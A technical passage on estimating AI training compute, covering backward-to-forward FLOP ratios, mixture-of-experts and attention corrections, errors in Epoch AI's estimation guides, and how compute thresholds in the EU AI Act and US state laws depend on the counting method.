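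McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted ordinary language models into looped ones. They trained some with an average of 32 loops forward and at most the last 8 backward, so the looped block takes 32 units of computation forward and 16 backward, a ratio of 0.5:1. One of their models has four layers in the block and four outside it, which run only once. With all eight layers included, the model makes 132 layer passes forward and the equivalent of 72 backward, or 0.55:1. Tripling the forward FLOP would overstate this model's training compute by a factor of almost two. McLeish and colleagues instead count 6 FLOP per token for parameters that take part in the backward pass and 2 for those that don't, and count a parameter again each time a loop uses it. *Parcae* (2026) uses the same formula.

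It is unclear whether truncation is worthwhile. *Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 600 training runs with different numbers of forward and backward loops. Eight loops forward and two backward use 12 units of compute, as do four forward and four backward, but the backward-to-forward ratios are 0.5:1 and 2:1. The four-loop model reached a lower loss at each of five model sizes, though the gap shrank from 0.028 at the smallest size to 0.009 at the largest. Truncation did help when the number of forward loops was fixed. With eight, the fitted scaling law predicts that training only two saves 34% of the compute. Developers who can choose both numbers would do better with full backpropagation, which has the standard 2:1 ratio.

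The matrix multiplications in optimizers such as Muon, described earlier, raise the ratio only slightly at realistic sizes. Losses that contain derivatives of the network's output, as in networks that solve physics equations, can raise it much more, because the computer has to differentiate the network just to calculate the loss. *Transformed Diffusion-Wave fPINNs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) aims to improve one direct approach that differentiates the network at many extra points for every training point.

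### Active parameters and long contexts

6ND can be badly wrong for mixture-of-experts models and long contexts even when the 2:1 ratio holds. The error is in the forward FLOP count, and it affects the total because the backward count is calculated as twice the forward count.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Each expert that processes a token needs the usual one multiplication forward and two backward, and the others need none. N must therefore count only active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token. *Beam Model Technical Report* counts parameters this way. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Huawei's Ascend chips, also counts only activated experts, with weights of 1 for forward and 2 for backward computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 18 times its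 active 37 billion. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* discusses an estimate of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training it. Using the total parameter count would raise this to more than 5 × 10²⁵.

With long contexts, the missing FLOP are those of the attention core, the term that Kaplan and colleagues dropped. Its cost per token grows with the length of the sequence. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* adds a term for it:

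training FLOP per token = 6 × (parameters without embeddings) + 12 × layers × width × sequence length.

For a model with about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the first term is 45.0 billion FLOP and the second is 12.9 billion. Leaving out attention would undercount the total by 22%. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, the second term would grow to 206 billion and 6ND would cover less than a fifth of the computation.

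This formula counts attention between all pairs of tokens. In most language models, a token can attend only to earlier ones, and a good kernel skips nearly all the other pairs. *FlashAttention-3* therefore halves its count for such models, and *HyperParallel-FSDP* includes only the permitted pairs. Kaplan and colleagues' attention term is also half as large as this formula's. Halving the formula's attention term reduces attention's share of the total from 22% to 12.5% at 8,192 tokens, and from 82% to 70% at 131,072.

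The attention core's share of the FLOP can be much smaller if developers pack several short documents into one sequence and keep tokens from attending to other documents. Beam's pretraining restricts attention in this way, and the attention core took only about 2% of the FLOP, so sequence length alone is not enough to correct the forward count. Without this restriction, attention at 131,072 tokens would take up so much of the FLOP that FlashAttention's repeated multiplication would raise the executed ratio for the 8-billion-parameter model to between 2.3 and 2.4.

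## How Epoch's estimates and legal thresholds use the ratio

Many published figures for training compute assume a backward-forward ratio of 2. Epoch AI uses this ratio to fill gaps in its database of notable models, and the European Union recommends that developers use a formula containing it to determine which rules apply to them. An error of a third in estimated compute can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold, but it matters little in the database, where many entries are far less certain.

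### Counting operations

Epoch AI uses the developer's own compute figure if there is one. If the developer only describes the model and its training data, Epoch AI counts the operations:

training compute = forward FLOP per example × 3 × examples × epochs

An epoch is one run through the training data. The factor of 3 comes from the ratio of 2, and for a language model the formula becomes 6ND. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a recent model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 1.7 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹², or 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

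Epoch AI's example is the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model from *Attention Is All You Need*. Epoch puts the forward pass at 310 million FLOP per token. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, which is 7.5 billion tokens, so the total is 310 million × 3 × 7.5 billion, or 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

That estimate contains a weaker assumption than the factor of 3. It assumes that each of the model's 16 attention heads reads 64 numbers per token, but each head reads the token's whole vector of 1,024 numbers and reduces it to 64. Correcting this raises the forward pass to about 415 million FLOP per token and training to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a third more than the original estimate. Raising the backward-to-forward ratio from 2 to 3 would have increased the total by the same amount.

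### Estimating from chip time

If a developer reports the hardware but not enough about the model, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying chip time by the chip's peak speed and by utilization. For Image GPT, an image generator from OpenAI, Epoch uses 2,500 days on a single NVIDIA V100 chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. It assumes a utilization of 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

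This formula does not include the ratio, but the ratio can affect the result through the utilization rate. Suppose a developer's chips could have performed 10²⁴ FLOP during a training run, 6ND is 4 × 10²³, and the developer divides the second figure by the first to report a utilization of 40%. Anyone who multiplies the chips' capacity by that 40% gets 6ND back. If the backward pass took three times as many FLOP as the forward pass, the true total would be 5.3 × 10²³, and both methods would underestimate it by the same amount. An estimator who uses the 40% for a similar model also assumes that the backward pass takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass.

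Epoch AI compared the two methods on a few models for its 2022 guide to estimating compute, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. The comparison is a useful check on reported chip hours and parameter counts, but a weak check on the ratio. Changing the ratio from 2 to 3 would increase the total by a factor of only 1.33, which could easily go unnoticed when the results differ by as much as 1.7. The methods also may not be independent, because one of the guide's utilization ranges, 30% to 75%, comes from Hobbhahn's companion study, where he calculated some rates by multiplying a forward count by 3.

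Epoch AI prefers counting operations because utilization is usually a guess. It puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30% to 50%, and a compute estimate based on 50% is 1.67 times as large as one based on 30%.

### Closed models and error bands

Developers of the leading closed models often publish neither the parameter count nor the chip time. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. When details are scarce, it can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known, and then finds the compute that matches the closed model's scores. For leading language models from 2024, it used only reference models trained about as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more efficiently.

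The ratio probably affects these estimates too, since compute figures for open models often come from 6ND. If an error in the ratio made the compute figures for all the reference models wrong by the same factor, the estimates for closed models would be wrong by that factor too, but comparisons between models would still hold.

Epoch AI labels each entry by its uncertainty, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval. The table compares these intervals with some of the errors that can affect an estimate.

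| Source of uncertainty | Factor by which the total could change |
|---|---|
| Ratio of 3 instead of 2 | 1.33 |
| Utilization of 50% instead of 30% | 1.67 |
| Unreported number format (for MedBERT, a medical language model) | 4 |
| "Confident" label | 3 in either direction |
| "Likely" label | 10 in either direction |
| "Speculative" label, used for GPT-4 | 31 in either direction |

Even full activation recomputation, which turns 6ND into 8ND, would leave an otherwise accurate entry well inside the "Confident" interval.

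### Mistakes in the 2022 guide

The main text of the 2022 guide uses a ratio of 2 and a multiplier of 3, but two of its appendices use higher figures. The appendix on dropout counts 2 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass and 5 in the backward pass, a ratio of 2.5. The appendix on recurrent networks multiplies the forward FLOP by 3.5. Epoch AI gives no derivation for the 5. The correct count is about 4 with a large batch, so the higher figures look like they were left over from an earlier draft. Using a multiplier of 3.5 instead of 3 would raise an estimate by 17%.

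A worked example in the main text contains a much larger mistake. It describes a network that reads sequences of images with a convolutional layer followed by an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer. The images are 400 × 400 pixels with 5 channels, and the layer has 16 filters, each 5 pixels wide, that move two pixels at a time. The guide's table of layers gives the correct formula for the forward pass:

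forward FLOP = 2 × K² × H × W × C × D / S²

Here K is the width of the filter, H and W are the height and width of the image, C is the number of channels, D is the number of filters and S is the step size. The table's formula gives 160 million FLOP per image. The example uses H²W² instead of K²HW, so its result is 1.024 trillion FLOP, 6,400 times too high.

The mistake also makes the convolutional layer look dominant. The example ignores the LSTM, which takes 1.31 billion FLOP per image, eight times the correct figure for the convolutional layer. With both layers included, training takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The guide's answer is 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 700 times as much, a gap that even the "Speculative" interval would not cover.

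Epoch AI's newer guide to its database repeats the H²W² formula in its table of layers. Estimates for language models don't use that row, but anyone counting operations in an image classifier should take the formula from the 2022 table.

### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute, but it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total FLOP of a large training run before it starts.

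The Commission's guidelines add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission generally treats a model trained above this threshold as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright. The threshold is indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

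An annex to the guidelines gives the formula 6·P·D for counting the training compute of "some dense large language models", where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. It cites Kaplan and colleagues for this formula, not Epoch AI or the 2021 analysis, and it never states the 2:1 ratio separately. Developers may also use chip time, or any other method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report.

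### What counts toward the total

The European Commission lets developers leave activation recomputation out of their FLOP count, which can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 6ND, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8ND, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model stays below the threshold because the recomputation doesn't count. The 30% margin would not have covered the difference, since 8ND is 33% more than 6ND.

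One of the annex's examples is just as close to the lower threshold. It has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP by 6ND. Including full recomputation would raise the total to 1.003 × 10²³ FLOP.

Developers who estimate from chip time have to choose a utilization rate that matches whether they count recomputation. The annex calls for average "GPU utilisation" but does not specify whether this includes recomputation. To exclude it, developers need model FLOP utilization, not the higher hardware FLOP utilization.

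The assumed utilization rate can matter as much as the ratio. The annex estimates that an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips used about 10²³ FLOP, assuming 50% utilization. At 40%, which Epoch AI's 2022 guide suggests for networks other than large language models, the total is 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which puts the model below the threshold.

Generating synthetic training data can add more FLOP than recomputation does. For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers must count the forward passes that produced any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discarded. The European Commission's example is a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the model being trained generated the samples, and all are equally long, generation takes 2N FLOP per token and training takes 6N. For each token of sample length, generating 100 samples therefore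 takes 200N FLOP and training on 10 takes 60N, for a total of 260N. In the 100-billion-parameter case, generating 5 trillion non-public tokens with a model of the same size would add 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to the threshold.

The same rule seems to cover the answers a model generates for its own training, though the annex does not mention reinforcement learning. The annex's general principle, that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, supports this reading. However, the annex exempts the compute used to train a separate reward model.

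A different test applies to companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. When both companies train every weight, the factor of 6 cancels out, so the limit is a third of the original number of training tokens. LoRA at a low rank takes about 4N FLOP per token instead of 6N, so a company that counts the operations it actually performs could train on about half the original number of tokens before reaching the limit.

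### When the annex allows 6ND

A footnote in the annex limits the formula to models whose number of parameters is significantly larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, so that attention uses negligible compute. This misstates the condition in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, which compares a twelfth of the context length with the model's width.

The footnote's version excludes almost no models, because a twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 10,900, and any modern language model has far more parameters than that. The earlier example with 8 billion parameters has a width of 4,096, so it fails the original condition at this context length, and 6ND misses most of its computation. At 8,192 tokens, if the attention count includes only earlier tokens, the missing part is about 14% of the 6ND figure, which is within the 30% margin.

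Developers of mixture-of-experts models also need to be careful with the formula, because the annex defines P as the total number of parameters and limits the formula to dense models. Applying it to DeepSeek-V3 would put the model far above the 10²⁵ threshold, although a count based on active parameters puts it well below. The annex's more general method, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each, avoids this error.

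It is not entirely clear whether the Commission changed the guidelines in 2026. The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives a publication date of 18 July 2025 and mentions no revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a client update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. It still gives 10²³ FLOP as the indicative threshold, so the dates may be wrong. Parliament and the member states did amend the AI Act itself in July 2026. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists delays for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and simpler paperwork, but no change to the compute threshold.

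### Disputes over where to draw the line

The threshold of 10²⁵ has had critics in Europe since before the rules took effect. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

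California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting full recomputation would put a model over that threshold only if its 6ND total were between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

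Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold for federal law in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to companies that develop models requiring more than 10²⁵ training FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less compute to train in the future, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

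David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold on 30 November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. Sacks said leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much, so the rules would reach smaller developers, who are less able to bear the costs (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most such developers through its revenue and spending tests, which the article does not mention. Sacks is still right that the threshold is far below the frontier, and the choice of counting method could not explain a hundredfold gap.

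California may come to rely less on compute in regulating AI. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for strengthening its AI law, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing, and state powers to shut down dangerous models and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. If the baseline standards applied to every AI company, a developer would not need a FLOP count to know whether it had to meet them.
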